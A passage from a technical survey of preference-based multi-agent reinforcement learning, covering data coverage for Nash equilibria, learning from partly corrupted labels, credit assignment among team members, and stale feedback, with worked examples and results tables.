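*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Natalia Zhang, Xinqi Wang and colleagues, extends this argument to games with many steps. The learner has a fixed set $D$ of compared recordings, with a separate label for each agent, and cannot collect more. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner has to estimate the weights. The information that the comparisons give about them is

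$$\Sigma_D=\lambda I+\sum_{(\tau,\tau')\in D}\big(\psi(\tau)-\psi(\tau')\big)\big(\psi(\tau)-\psi(\tau')\big)^{\top}$$

where $\psi(\tau)$ lists the features of recording $\tau$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The matrix adds up the ways in which the compared recordings differ. The uncertainty about the reward for a case with features $x$ is $\sqrt{x^{\top}\Sigma_D^{-1}x}$, which stays large if the compared recordings never differ in those features. The uncertainty of a joint policy, $U_D(\pi)$, adds this up over the steps that the policy is expected to take, plus a similar term for how well the recordings show what each action leads to.

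In the two-by-two game, set the reward for (L,L) to zero, give each of the other three cases its own feature, and let $\lambda=1$. After $n$ comparisons of (R,R) with (L,L), the uncertainty about the reward for (R,R) is $1/\sqrt{1+n}$, or 0.10 after 100 labels, while the uncertainty about (R,L) and (L,R) is still 1. One reward must be set to zero because comparisons don't determine the overall level of reward. The paper's proof omits this step, and without it the uncertainty about (R,R) would level off at 0.71.

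The paper defines three degrees of coverage for a Nash equilibrium $\pi^*$. The last column below shows how many joint choices each degree would require if ten agents each chose once between two actions and the equilibrium were deterministic.

| Coverage | What the data must show | Quantity that must be small | Joint choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-policy | The equilibrium | $U_D(\pi^*)$ | 1 |
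| Unilateral | The equilibrium, and every case where one agent departs from it | $\max_{i,\pi_i}U_D(\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i})$ | 11 |
| Uniform | Every joint policy | $\max_{\pi}U_D(\pi)$ | 1,024 |

The first theorem shows that single-policy coverage is not enough. For any algorithm, there is a game and a dataset that covers the game's equilibrium well, yet the algorithm's output has a Nash gap of at least 0.5. The Nash gap here is the sum of what each agent could gain by changing only its own policy. The proof uses a pair of games much like A and B. The second theorem shows that unilateral coverage is enough for some algorithm to find an approximate equilibrium. A lone agent needs only data that cover its best policy.

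Unilateral coverage comes from earlier work by Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, who studied games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Their datasets contain the rewards as numbers, so the problem doesn't arise because preference labels are crude. In their example, player 1 wants a high number, player 2 wants a low one, and the data omit only one of the four cases:

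| | Player 2 chooses $b_1$ | Player 2 chooses $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Player 1 chooses $a_2$ | Unseen: 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$ if the missing number is 0 and $(a_2,b_2)$ if it is 1. An algorithm's output has a Nash gap of at least 0.25 in one of the two games, however much data it has on the other three cases. Cui and Du conclude that no weaker condition works for all games of this kind, although a particular game may need less. Imitation learning has a similar requirement, which is why Freihaut and colleagues query experts about what to do after a deviation.

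### Pessimism about staying, optimism about leaving

Algorithms that learn from fixed recordings usually rely on pessimism. They score uncertain behaviour at the low end of its plausible range, so that they don't choose something merely because the data fail to show its faults. In a game, an algorithm also has to guard against underestimating what an agent could gain by leaving the proposed equilibrium. The algorithm in the second theorem therefore gives every joint policy the score

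$$\widehat{\text{Gap}}(\pi)=\sum_i\Big[\overline V_i^{\dagger}(\pi_{-i})-\underline V_i(\pi)\Big]$$

and returns the policy with the lowest score. Here $\underline V_i(\pi)$ is a low estimate of what agent $i$ earns if everyone follows $\pi$, and $\overline V_i^{\dagger}(\pi_{-i})$ is a high estimate of what it could earn by playing a best response. With high probability, the true Nash gap is no larger than this score.

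Suppose the algorithm knows only that payoffs in the two-by-two game lie between 0 and 2. At (L,L), each agent earns 1 and might earn 2 by switching, so the score is 2. The score for (R,R) is also 2, so the algorithm cannot choose between them. Once evaluators have judged enough comparisons involving (R,L) and (L,R), the score for (R,R) in game A falls towards 0, while the score for (L,L) approaches 1.

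The algorithm proves that learning is possible, but it is impractical for training a team because it has to search through all joint policies. Two agents with two actions each and 20 states have about 1.1 trillion joint policies, even counting only deterministic ones.

For their experiments, Natalia Zhang's team used a simpler method. They trained a reward model for each agent and an imitation model $\pi_b$ that predicts what the recorded teams did. They then trained the agents offline to maximise

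$$\sum_h\big[r_{\text{std}}(s_h,\mathbf a_h)+\beta\log\pi_b(s_h,\mathbf a_h)\big]$$

where $r_{\text{std}}$ is the sum of the agents' predicted rewards on a standardised scale and $\mathbf a_h$ is their joint action at step $h$. The second term penalises joint actions that are rare in the data, and $\beta$ sets its strength. This keeps the team close to recorded behaviour, but nothing in the objective measures what an agent could gain by departing from it.

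### What the experiments tested

The researchers used four simulated tasks. In Spread, agents try to cover landmarks without colliding. In Tag, three predators chase a faster prey, whose policy the researchers kept fixed. In Reference, two agents each have to reach a landmark that only the other knows, so they must communicate. The fourth task was the cooking game Overcooked.

The recordings came from teams of fully trained experts, teams of "rookies" whose training had stopped early, agents acting at random, and "unilateral" teams in which one rookie joined a group of experts. The researchers combined these in four ratios. Every mixture had 38,400 recordings for Spread, Tag and Reference, or 960 for Overcooked, and ten times as many pairs. A program labelled the pairs by applying the Bradley–Terry model to their true returns, so the experiments involved no human evaluators. Higher returns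 are better:

| Dataset | Expert : unilateral : rookie : random | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −21.16 ± 0.54 | −18.89 ± 0.60 | 238.89 ± 3.50 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −21.03 ± 0.44 | −18.80 ± 0.63 | 221.80 ± 26.66 |
| Mix-Expert | 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −20.98 ± 0.54 | −18.80 ± 0.44 | 35.26 ± 55.19 |
| Pure-Expert | 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −21.01 ± 0.57 | −28.97 ± 2.89 | 3.36 ± 7.19 |

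The mixture made little difference in Spread. In Tag, which demands precise movement, the share of expert data mattered more than variety. The paper doesn't give the number of random seeds for this comparison. It reports ten seeds for its tests of the method's settings and five for a test with larger teams. The figure of 238.89 ± 3.50 appears again in the tests of the settings.

Expert-only data have a weakness besides lacking unilateral coverage, so the Overcooked results support the need for that coverage less strongly than they appear to. Every pair compares two teams of similar skill, so the labels contain little information about what makes play good. In Reference, the reward model trained on such pairs gave no useful signal. Its error was 2.33 on a standardised scale where 2 means no correlation with the true reward, compared with 1.09 to 1.19 for the other datasets. Adding random play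 was enough to fix this. Mix-Expert, which has no unilateral recordings, did as well in Reference as Mix-Unilateral.

In Overcooked, recordings of random play were not enough, and the big improvement came when recordings of unilateral teams replaced some of the expert ones. The unilateral recordings show one agent departing from expert play, as the theory requires, but they also show teams of intermediate skill, which could help the reward model learn what separates a competent team from a random one. Replacing them with the same number of recordings from all-rookie teams would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. The reward model's measured error doesn't distinguish them either, because in Overcooked it was lowest for Pure-Expert, which had the worst return, and the researchers consider the measure unreliable there. A model that rewards cooking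 a dish ranks teams much like one that rewards serving it, but the two score individual steps very differently.

The theorem about single-policy coverage also doesn't explain why Pure-Expert failed. The practical method maximises the sum of the agents' rewards, which in effect treats the team as one agent choosing joint actions, and for a single agent, covering the best policy is enough in theory. A lack of contrast or a problem with offline training seems a more likely cause. The experiments measured how much the teams earned, not how much any member could gain by changing its policy alone. They are good evidence that varied data helps, but the case for unilateral coverage depends on the proofs.

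The penalty for rare actions also had a large effect. With the Diversified data, the Overcooked team earned 0 without the penalty, 149.53 with $\beta=1$, and 238.89 with $\beta=10$. At $\beta=10$, any joint action with a probability below 37% under the imitation model receives the maximum penalty of 10, so the team has a strong incentive to copy what is common in the data. The method also performed poorly with larger teams. With seven agents in Spread, teams trained on either Mix-Unilateral or Pure-Expert did worse than agents acting at random.

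### When some of the labels are wrong

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, study learning from a dataset that an attacker has partly corrupted. The attacker sees the whole dataset and can alter both recordings and labels in up to a fraction $\epsilon < 1/2$ of the samples. The researchers still assume that rewards are weighted sums of features and that honest labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. For rewards, they define coverage by the differences between recordings, which suits comparison data.

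Their algorithms first estimate the rewards with a trimmed fit, which keeps the samples that agree best with the model and drops the rest. They then look for a joint policy with a small estimated gap, much as in the theorem above. With $n$ agents and $m$ samples, and leaving out the other factors, they prove these bounds:

| What the algorithm finds | Coverage | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Uniform | $n\epsilon^{1-o(1)}+n/\sqrt m$ |
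| Nash equilibrium | Unilateral | $n\sqrt\epsilon+n/\sqrt m+n/\sqrt{T_1}$ |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | Unilateral | $n\sqrt\epsilon+n/\sqrt m+n/\sqrt{T_1}+n^2/T_2$ |

$T_1$ and $T_2$ are numbers of optimisation steps, so more computation shrinks those terms. More data shrinks only the term with $m$, and the error from corruption remains. Under uniform coverage, that error is nearly proportional to $\epsilon$. If 1% of the samples are corrupt, the error is of the order of 0.01 per agent under uniform coverage and 0.1 under unilateral coverage. To halve the error, corruption must fall to about half its original level under uniform coverage, and to about a quarter under unilateral coverage.

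The omitted factors can be large. The full bound for uniform coverage includes one that grows exponentially with the number of steps in the game and reaches about 22,000 at ten steps. The theorem also requires the coverage to be strong relative to the corruption. The researchers report no experiments, and they leave open whether $\sqrt\epsilon$ is the best possible rate under unilateral coverage.

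Both algorithms for finding a Nash equilibrium have to check every joint policy. The third algorithm avoids this by finding a weaker solution, a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this kind of equilibrium, a shared plan may coordinate the agents' choices, and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore the plan. The third algorithm's running time still grows faster than any polynomial, but far more slowly than that of a search through all joint policies.

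A coarse correlated equilibrium is an easier target, but finding one requires more information from the labels. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (Barakat, 2026) considers labels that show which option an agent prefers but not how strongly. Two games can then produce the same labels but have different coarse correlated equilibria, because these equilibria depend on averages across the other agents' choices, which depend on the size of each gain and loss. Both games have the same pure Nash equilibria, in which nobody randomises. The algorithm of Nika and colleagues can aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium because the Bradley–Terry model lets it infer how much better an option is from how often evaluators prefer it.

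### Outdated labels as corrupted labels

An engineer might hope to use these methods on labels that have become outdated because a partner has learned. None of the theorems was designed for this, so what follows is inference.

Nika's team use a model in which the recordings include every agent's actions and the reward function never changes. In this model, a learning partner changes which situations appear in the data, but the old labels remain correct. A corruption-robust method doesn't solve this coverage problem. Old labels are misleading if the evaluators' standards have changed, or if the reward model doesn't take the partner's actions as an input.

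The corridor example shows how large that last effect can be. Evaluators who compared expected returns preferred left in 82% of the early comparisons and 12% of the later ones. Making the early batch match the later one would require changing about 70% of the early labels. In a dataset with equal numbers of comparisons from each period, this amounts to 35% corruption. That is within the limit of one half, but $\sqrt{0.35}$ is about 0.6, so the bound would guarantee very little. Once early labels make up more than about 71% of the data, the corruption exceeds one half and the theorems no longer apply.

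A trimmed fit could even make matters worse, because it doesn't use the labels' dates. Outdated labels largely agree with one another, so if they are in the majority, the fit may keep them and drop the recent ones as outliers. An engineer normally knows when each label was collected, so discounting old labels makes better use of the available information.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, measure change by adding up how far the payoffs move over time, which fits drift better than counting bad labels. They prove that if a learner sees only rankings based on current payoffs, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret will vanish, even with two actions. Their algorithms do achieve this if the total movement grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In the corridor, that condition holds if robot 2 eventually settles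 on a side, but fails if the robots keep swapping sides at a steady rate.

### Choosing what to have judged

Unilateral coverage is hard to plan for, because an engineer who doesn't yet know the equilibrium cannot record departures from it. Some common ways of collecting data don't aim for it. *O-MAPL* pairs recordings from poor, medium and expert datasets and labels them by their source or with a language model. This gives a reward model the contrast it needs, but doesn't ensure that any recording shows one agent departing from an expert team's behaviour while the others keep to it. Mu and colleagues collect comparisons from the current policy, so the data change as the team learns. Their convergence theorem assumes that every relevant situation has some chance of appearing in the data, which may stop being true once the team settles into a routine, unless its members keep exploring.

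Barakat's analysis suggests collecting comparisons in which one agent's action changes and the others' actions stay fixed, because a pure equilibrium depends only on these. Barakat also gives a learning rule for continuous actions, such as speeds, that uses one such comparison per agent per round. The rule converges to the set of equilibria with probability 1 if a single hidden score ranks each agent's own options correctly whatever the others do. A team with one shared reward meets this condition, because the reward is such a score.

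Krupa and Bemporad (2026), in *Learning generalized Nash equilibria from pairwise preferences*, choose the comparisons actively. They start with 50 random comparisons for each agent and fit a model of each agent's costs. Each round then has four steps:

1. Compute an equilibrium of the fitted model, with an added incentive to explore unfamiliar decisions.
2. For each agent, compute the best response to the others' decisions in that equilibrium, and add some random noise.
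3. Ask each agent which of its two decisions it prefers, with the others' decisions held fixed.
4. Refit the model to all the answers.

The incentive to explore and the noise both shrink over time, so the later questions concentrate on departures from the estimated equilibrium. This is close to what unilateral coverage requires, except that the method has to learn where the equilibrium is. The researchers tested it on three control problems in which three or four agents jointly steer a system. After 200 rounds, the agents' costs typically differed from those at a computed equilibrium by 0.1% to 1.2% of the range of costs. The answers came from exact formulas and contained no mistakes. The researchers do not prove that the method always converges. With human evaluators, someone would also have to keep the other agents' policies fixed while each pair was tested.

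Methods for a single robot choose questions by a different criterion. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) selects the comparison whose answer should reveal the most about the reward weights. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also designs new environments for the comparisons. It samples several reward functions that fit the answers so far and looks for pairs of movements that those functions rank differently.

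In a team, the most useful question for finding an equilibrium may differ from the one that is most informative about the reward. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint choices, and learning every reward means covering all of them. Checking whether one joint choice is stable takes only ten kinds of comparison, one for each agent switching to its other action. But a stable choice can still be a poor equilibrium, as when both corridor robots keep left, so some of the labels should compare whole joint behaviours directly.

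## Dividing a team's feedback among its members

A preference label on a whole team doesn't show which member earned it, a problem researchers call credit assignment. When one agent improves and evaluators start to prefer the team's recordings, the shared label also rewards whatever the other agents were doing, including any bad habits.

### One label for two robots

Suppose two robots deliver parcels, and an evaluator compares an early recording of them with a later one. Between the recordings, robot 1 learned to load parcels properly, which adds 3 to the team's reward. Robot 2 learned nothing and still chooses at random between a direct route and a detour that lowers the team's reward by 1. It happened to take the direct route in the early recording and the detour in the later one. The team's reward is still 2 higher in the later recording, so under the Bradley–Terry model the evaluator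 prefers that recording 88% of the time.

Suppose the reward model has a separate score for each robot's behaviour, and every score starts at zero. If the evaluator prefers the later recording, one training step raises the scores for proper loading and the detour, and lowers the scores for clumsy loading and the direct route, all by the same amount.

More labels partly correct the mistake. Robot 2 is as likely to take the detour in the early recording as in the later one, and when the detour is in the early recording, the later one is better by 4 and wins 98% of the time. But among pairs that differ in robot 2's route, the recording with the detour still wins 45% of the time, whereas it would win 27% if robot 1 behaved the same in both. If the engineer trains robot 2 on a reward model whose only input is robot 2's route, the model therefore scores the detour 0.2 below the direct route instead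 of 1 below. With only 50 such labels, there is about a one in five chance that the detour wins more than half of them, and the model then scores it above the direct route. This would almost never happen if robot 1 behaved the same in both recordings.

Adding robot 1's behaviour as an input removes the bias, but the model still needs several times as many labels, because robot 1's improvement determines the outcome of most comparisons.

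Kou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*, built datasets around this problem. They used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles from the video game *StarCraft II* in which a separate agent controls each unit. In one example, a team label favours a clip in which three units are moderately skilled and two are poor over a clip in which those three are poor and the other two are moderately skilled. A learner that copies the preferred clip copies the poor play of the last two units and ignores their better play in the other clip.

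### An evaluator for each agent

MAGPIE, the method of Mu and colleagues, gives every agent its own evaluator. The idealised form described earlier changes one agent's policy at a time and keeps the change if that agent's evaluator prefers the result. This would prevent the confusion over the parcels, because robot 1 would have the same policy in both recordings.

The idealised form is impractical, since an evaluator may have to judge every policy an agent could adopt. It also needs long recordings. If any two recordings differ by at least $\delta$ in total reward, and no single step's reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size, the proof requires a length of at least

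$$H\ge \frac{\ln\big(\delta(1-\gamma)/(2r_{\max})\big)}{\ln\gamma}$$

For $\delta=1$, $r_{\max}=1$ and the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, this is 528 steps. The clips in the experiments had between 3 and 20.

The practical version doesn't rely on that result. It works as follows:

1. The team acts under its current policies, and the system stores what happens.
2. At regular intervals, each evaluator compares 300 pairs of clips with its own agent in mind.
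3. A separate reward model for each agent learns to predict that evaluator's choices. Its inputs are the full state and every agent's action.
4. The system adds up the agents' predicted rewards, rescores its stored experience with the new total, and trains the whole team on it.

For the last step, Mu's team used QMIX, a standard algorithm that learns a value for each agent and combines these into a value for the team. They prove that if the reward models match the evaluators perfectly, any joint policy that maximises the summed reward is a Nash equilibrium for the true team reward. If each of the $n$ models is instead wrong by up to $\epsilon_r$ per step, no agent can raise the sum of the evaluators' true rewards by more than $2n\epsilon_r/(1-\gamma)$ by changing only its own policy. For three agents, an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, that limit is 6, which is much larger than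 the error because small mistakes add up over many steps.

The theory requires judgements to be consistent as well as stable over time, so an evaluator who prefers clip A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. A script that computes a score for each clip meets both conditions automatically, but people may not. According to the paper, evaluators may be scripts, and scripts produced all the labels in its experiments.

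The evaluators' scores must also be on the same scale to be summed. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives larger rewards when an evaluator answers more consistently, so an agent with a more consistent evaluator could have more weight in the sum than its teammates.

Mu and colleagues tested MAGPIE on three simple simulated tasks and a phone production line. On the line, three agents set the speeds for mounting components, assembly and testing. The true reward was 0.5 for each finished phone, minus 1 for each item that overflowed a buffer and 0.02 for each unit of energy used. On all four tasks, over five random seeds, MAGPIE did about as well as QMIX trained on the true reward, though it ended slightly lower on the task of covering landmarks. On that task, it also did about as well as QMIX when there were up to six agents.

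MAGPIE outperformed two methods that used one label for the whole team, but the comparison favoured it. Whenever the agents' preferences conflicted, the researchers gave the team a random label, to imitate an overloaded evaluator. If three agents' preferences were unrelated, three-quarters of the team labels would be random. A person could often do better than a random label by weighing one agent's large gain against another's small loss.

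Besides assigning credit to individual agents, MAGPIE can reduce the effect of changing teammates. Its reward models take everyone's actions as input, so old labels can stay valid after a partner changes, as in the corridor example. But the practical version loses the clean comparisons of the idealised one, because its stored clips come from periods when all the agents were learning.

### Harm that an agent's evaluator may miss

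Someone who watches only one agent may not notice what it does to the others. Suppose robot 1 learns to rush through a junction, which improves its deliveries by 2 but forces robot 2 to brake and lose 3. The team loses 1 overall, yet an evaluator who looks only at robot 1 prefers the new behaviour 88% of the time. The one-agent-at-a-time procedure would probably adopt it, because nobody asks robot 2's evaluator about it.

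Mu's team exclude this case by assuming that an agent's evaluator prefers a change exactly when it raises the whole team's return. To do this, the evaluator would have to judge the whole team, which is the difficult task that separate evaluators are supposed to avoid. For the summed reward, Mu's team also assume that the other agents never lose as much as the changed agent gains.

The practical version offers some protection even when these assumptions fail. If robot 2's evaluator marks down clips in which robot 2 has to brake, robot 2's reward model can learn that robot 1's rushing leads to the braking. The sum of the two rewards then correctly falls by 1. This works only if robot 2's evaluator sees such clips and the model identifies the rushing as the cause.

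A further safeguard in MAGPIE could work against this. It penalises the reward models when a clip preferred by one agent's evaluator has a lower predicted total reward for the team. Mu's team intend this to keep individual and team judgements consistent. But because the penalty acts on the predictions, it pushes the models to underestimate the harm when a preferred clip really is worse for the team.

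The penalty had a small weight in the experiments, and removing it made training only slightly less stable. The researchers explain that their scripts already judged each agent's contribution to the team. On the production line, for example, the script for the first station counted the whole line's output and any overflow at the next station. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when an evaluator looks at only one agent.

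### Labels on individual members

A single evaluator can also watch the whole team and judge its members separately. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning*, tried this with simulated unmanned boats. Five boats defended an island against five faster attackers, which headed straight for it. The method starts from a swarm that can already do the task:

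1. The swarm plays many episodes, and an evaluator marks each boat in an episode as good or poor.
2. A reward model learns to score every good boat above every poor one from the same episode.
3. At the end of each new episode, the system adds the boats' scores, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the original reward.
4. Each boat continues training on the combined reward.

Step 2 uses the Bradley–Terry model to compare two boats instead of two clips. A boat's score depends on its own path and the other boats' paths. An episode with three good boats and two poor ones gives six comparisons. An episode in which all five are good, or all five are poor, gives none. The reward model therefore learns how boats differ within an episode, but not directly whether the whole swarm has improved.

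Kim and colleagues tested three rules. They first trained reward models on either team labels or labels for individual boats, and compared how accurately the models predicted preferences. They then used the individual labels to continue training the swarm, which had defended the island in 85.3% of episodes before this further training.

| Rule | Accuracy, team labels | Accuracy, boat labels | Rule followed, before and after | Island defended, after |
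|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside a circle | 99.9% | 99.9% | 67.7% → 72.4% | 84.7% |
| Don't cross another boat's path dangerously | 80.6% | 99.3% | 38.6% → 45.0% | 89.5% |
| Take one attacker each | 84.0% | 94.7% | 51.6% → 59.9% | 88.7% |

Individual labels made no difference for the circle rule, which each boat can obey alone, but helped with the two rules that involve other boats. Behaviour changed much less than the gains in accuracy might suggest. The researchers didn't train a swarm with the team-label reward model, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from individual labels.

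A script written by ChatGPT labeled 10,000 episodes for each reward model and also measured how well the boats followed the rules. Deliberately corrupting 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on the path-crossing rule only from 99.3% to 95.0%. The choice of $\lambda$ mattered more. The swarm's success stayed fairly stable for $\lambda$ up to 5, but at 25 or more it fell to 0% for both rules the researchers reported, because the feedback outweighed the original task.

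This method assigns credit within an episode, and whether its labels still apply when teammates change depends on the evaluator's rule. If the rule is whether a boat is inside the circle, the other boats don't affect its label. But if the evaluator marks the least useful boats as poor, a boat that behaves the same way can go from good to poor when its teammates improve.

*DPM* (Kang, Lee and Yun, 2024) combines comparisons of whole clips with comparisons of individual agents' contributions. A language model supplies the preferences, and the method improved on earlier ones in StarCraft battles. According to Kou and colleagues, the model is GPT-4o, and it ranks the agents' actions at every step. For two clips of $T$ steps with $N$ agents, the rankings amount to $2T\times N(N-1)/2$ comparisons. With five agents and 50 steps, that is 1,000 comparisons for each pair of clips, far too many for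 a person to provide.

Mu and colleagues object that comparing members makes sense only if they have similar jobs. In one of their tasks, a speaker that can't move tells a listener where to go, so comparing how well the two moved isn't useful.

Kou and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each agent with itself in the other clip. Five agents then need five individual labels for each pair of clips, plus the team label. A model trained on both kinds of labels then estimates how well each agent did. The algorithm moves the policies towards the behaviour in the winning clip, weighting its better agents most, and away from the behaviour in the losing clip, weighting its worse agents most. Weighting the better agents most in both clips would also move the policies away from good behaviour in the losing clip. On one map, this cut the average return from 9.46 to 6.82.

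For each dataset, Kou's team used 500 labelled pairs and 3,000 unlabelled ones. On a hard map called "corridor", with medium-quality data, their method scored 13.7. A standard algorithm for learning from recordings scored 10.4 with the true reward. *Decoding Global Preferences*, by Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, describes a reward model that divides a team preference among agents and moments in time. The standard algorithm scored only 0.63 with that model, even though Kou's team trained the model on the individual labels too. On another map, the standard algorithm with the true reward outscored the new method, 17.7 to 12.6.

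The individual labels came from a script that knew which policy controlled each unit and always favoured the unit with the better policy. A person would see only the behaviour, and might rate a unit higher because stronger teammates had made its job easier. Comparing an agent with itself solves the problem of different roles, but people's labels could still depend on the teammates in each clip. The method learns from fixed recordings and cannot update these judgements when teammates change.

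### Splitting the value of a team's actions

*O-MAPL* needs only team labels and doesn't train a separate reward model. It uses the fact that values determine rewards. Let $Q_{\text{tot}}(s,\mathbf a)$ be the value of taking joint action $\mathbf a$ in state $s$, including all later rewards, and let $V_{\text{tot}}(s')$ be the value of the next state. The immediate reward is the difference:

$$r(s,\mathbf a)=Q_{\text{tot}}(s,\mathbf a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V_{\text{tot}}(s')\big]$$

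If a joint action is worth 5, the next state is worth 4 and the discount factor is 0.9, the reward must be $5-3.6=1.4$. The method uses this difference in place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry model, so that the labels train the values directly. The two values must also be consistent with each other, so a state's value has to be a soft maximum over the values of the joint actions available there. This soft maximum gives most weight to the best actions and accounts for how often they appear in the data.

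To divide the team's value, the method gives each agent its own functions $q_i$ and $v_i$, based on what that agent observes, and mixes them:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}=\sum_i w_i^q q_i(o_i,a_i)+b_q, \qquad V_{\text{tot}}=\sum_i w_i^v v_i(o_i)+b_v$$

The weights are never negative, so a higher value for one agent never lowers the team's value. The researchers chose a linear mixture partly because earlier work had found that a two-layer mixing network tends to overfit when data are limited. A linear mixture also makes the fit to the labels a concave function of the agents' values, so it has no inferior local peaks where training could get stuck. The researchers prove that a two-layer mixture lacks this property. The guarantee applies only to the agents' values, not to the parameters of the neural networks that calculate them.

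Training repeats three updates:

1. Adjust the $q_i$ and the mixing weights so that the model predicts the team labels better.
2. Adjust the $v_i$ so that $V_{\text{tot}}$ approaches the soft maximum of $Q_{\text{tot}}$.
3. Train each agent to imitate its recorded actions, giving each one the weight $e^{(Q_{\text{tot}}-V_{\text{tot}})/\beta}$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly the better joint actions count.

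In step 3, every agent receives the same weight for a given joint action. If robot 1 loads well while robot 2 takes the detour, both learn to imitate their own actions equally strongly. The method can still separate their contributions when the data contain many combinations of their actions. If the recorded agents chose their actions independently, robot 1's effect is on average the same for both of robot 2's routes, so it doesn't change which route robot 2 learns to prefer. This averaging is unreliable when there are few recordings.

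A sum with constant weights would also fail in the corridor, where the value of keeping left depends on the other robot. The practical version of *O-MAPL* avoids this by computing the weights and the added term for $Q_{\text{tot}}$ from everyone's observations and actions.

The researchers tested the method on 19 StarCraft battles, with 2,000 pairs of clips for each. One set of labels favoured the clip from the better dataset, and GPT-4o produced the other set. The table gives the average of the win rates they report for the 19 battles:

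| Method | Labels from dataset quality | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the preferred clips | 25.8% | 29.9% |
| Each agent learns separately from the team label | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| Train a reward model, then the team | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| Add the agents' values with equal weights | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| O-MAPL | 35.1% | 38.5% |

As the parcel example suggests, agents that learned separately from the team label did worse on average than agents that imitated the preferred clips. Most of O-MAPL's advantage came from combining the agents' values, since learned weights added only about three percentage points over equal weights. O-MAPL also had the highest returns on three tasks in which several agents controlled the joints of one simulated robot. But it won the hardest battle only 4.5% of the time with labels based on dataset quality, and 6.1% with labels from GPT-4o.

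The paper states that no human-labelled preference datasets exist for multi-agent learning. GPT-4o's labels may have led to higher win rates because GPT-4o judged what happened in each clip, and a good dataset can contain bad clips. These win rates don't show that people's labels would work as well.

O-MAPL assigns credit within a fixed set of recordings, so it doesn't adapt if a teammate later learns something new. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns while the team continues to act. Its labels come from the teams' total rewards or from a language model, and it estimates one advantage for the whole team and another for each agent. The labels can therefore reflect changes in the team's behavior, but comparing total rewards still doesn't show which member caused an improvement.

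### Judging only the neighbourhood

In a large network, such as traffic lights across a city, few people could judge the whole system. In *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to compare only the behaviour of an agent's neighbourhood over a limited number of steps. The neighbourhood contains every agent within $\kappa$ links of that agent. If four agents form a chain and $\kappa=1$, the evaluators for agent 2 see agents 1, 2 and 3.

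The method has no reward model. It tries small random changes and moves the policies towards those that evaluators like:

1. Each agent $i$ draws a random direction $v_i$ in which to change the numbers $\theta_i$ that define its policy.
2. The team runs its current policies, then runs them again with every agent's parameters shifted by $\mu v_i$. It repeats this pair of runs $K$ times.
3. For each pair, $M$ evaluators compare the two versions of an agent's neighbourhood. Let $\hat p_{i,k}$ be the share who prefer the changed version.
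4. Each agent updates its policy:

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\frac{\alpha}{K\mu}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\!\left(\frac{\hat p_{i,k}}{1-\hat p_{i,k}}\right)v_i$$

The logarithm reverses the Bradley–Terry model, turning the evaluators' votes into an estimated difference in reward. If 73% prefer the changed version, the estimate is about +1 and the agent moves in the direction it tried, while at 27% the estimate is about −1 and it moves the opposite way. The method keeps $\hat p_{i,k}$ slightly away from 0 and 1, where the logarithm would be infinite.

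Because all the agents change at once, this method has the same problem as the two parcel robots. If agent 1's change helps a lot and agent 2's change does a little harm, most evaluators prefer the result, and agent 2 moves in the wrong direction. The agents draw their changes independently, so these errors tend to cancel over many updates. Adding evaluators or runs within one update doesn't reduce the errors, because every run tests the same changes. In the researchers' analysis, the noise from these errors can grow with the square of the total number of policy parameters, and even four agents on a small grid had 500 parameters.

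The method collects new comparisons for every update, between the current team and a slightly changed version of it, so it doesn't rely on labels that became outdated as teammates learned. Within each update, however, neighbours still change simultaneously, which makes it harder to tell how much each agent's change affected the team's feedback.

The evaluators can also miss harm outside the neighbourhood. Dai and colleagues limit this error by assuming that an agent's next state depends only on its own action and the current states of its direct neighbours. Effects then take time to reach distant agents, and the discount factor gives later effects less weight. The part of their error bound that comes from ignoring distant agents is proportional to $\gamma^{\kappa+1}$. With a discount factor of 0.9, including agents one link further away reduces this part by only 10%.

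The experiments used a 5-by-5 grid where four agents had to reach a goal, and a hunting game with 20 predators. In both, the method outperformed a centralised preference method and a distributed method that received the true rewards. It came close to the best possible result in the grid. In the hunting game, its performance improved when the evaluators saw a larger neighbourhood.

In the grid, each agent used 500,000 judgements for a single update, with 1,000 evaluators each comparing 500 pairs of runs. The proof guarantees only that the team approaches a joint policy that small changes can't improve, which may not be a good one. Halving the permitted error requires more than 32 times as many judgements in total.

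The researchers suggest that a pretrained preference model could replace the evaluators. That would make the number of queries manageable, but once the agents learn something new, the model may have to judge behaviour that its training data doesn't cover.

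## Refreshing, reweighting and discarding old feedback

While a partner keeps learning, an engineer must decide how many older labels to use. Recent labels describe the present team, but there are few of them, so an estimate based on them alone is noisy. Adding older labels reduces the noise but makes the estimate less current.

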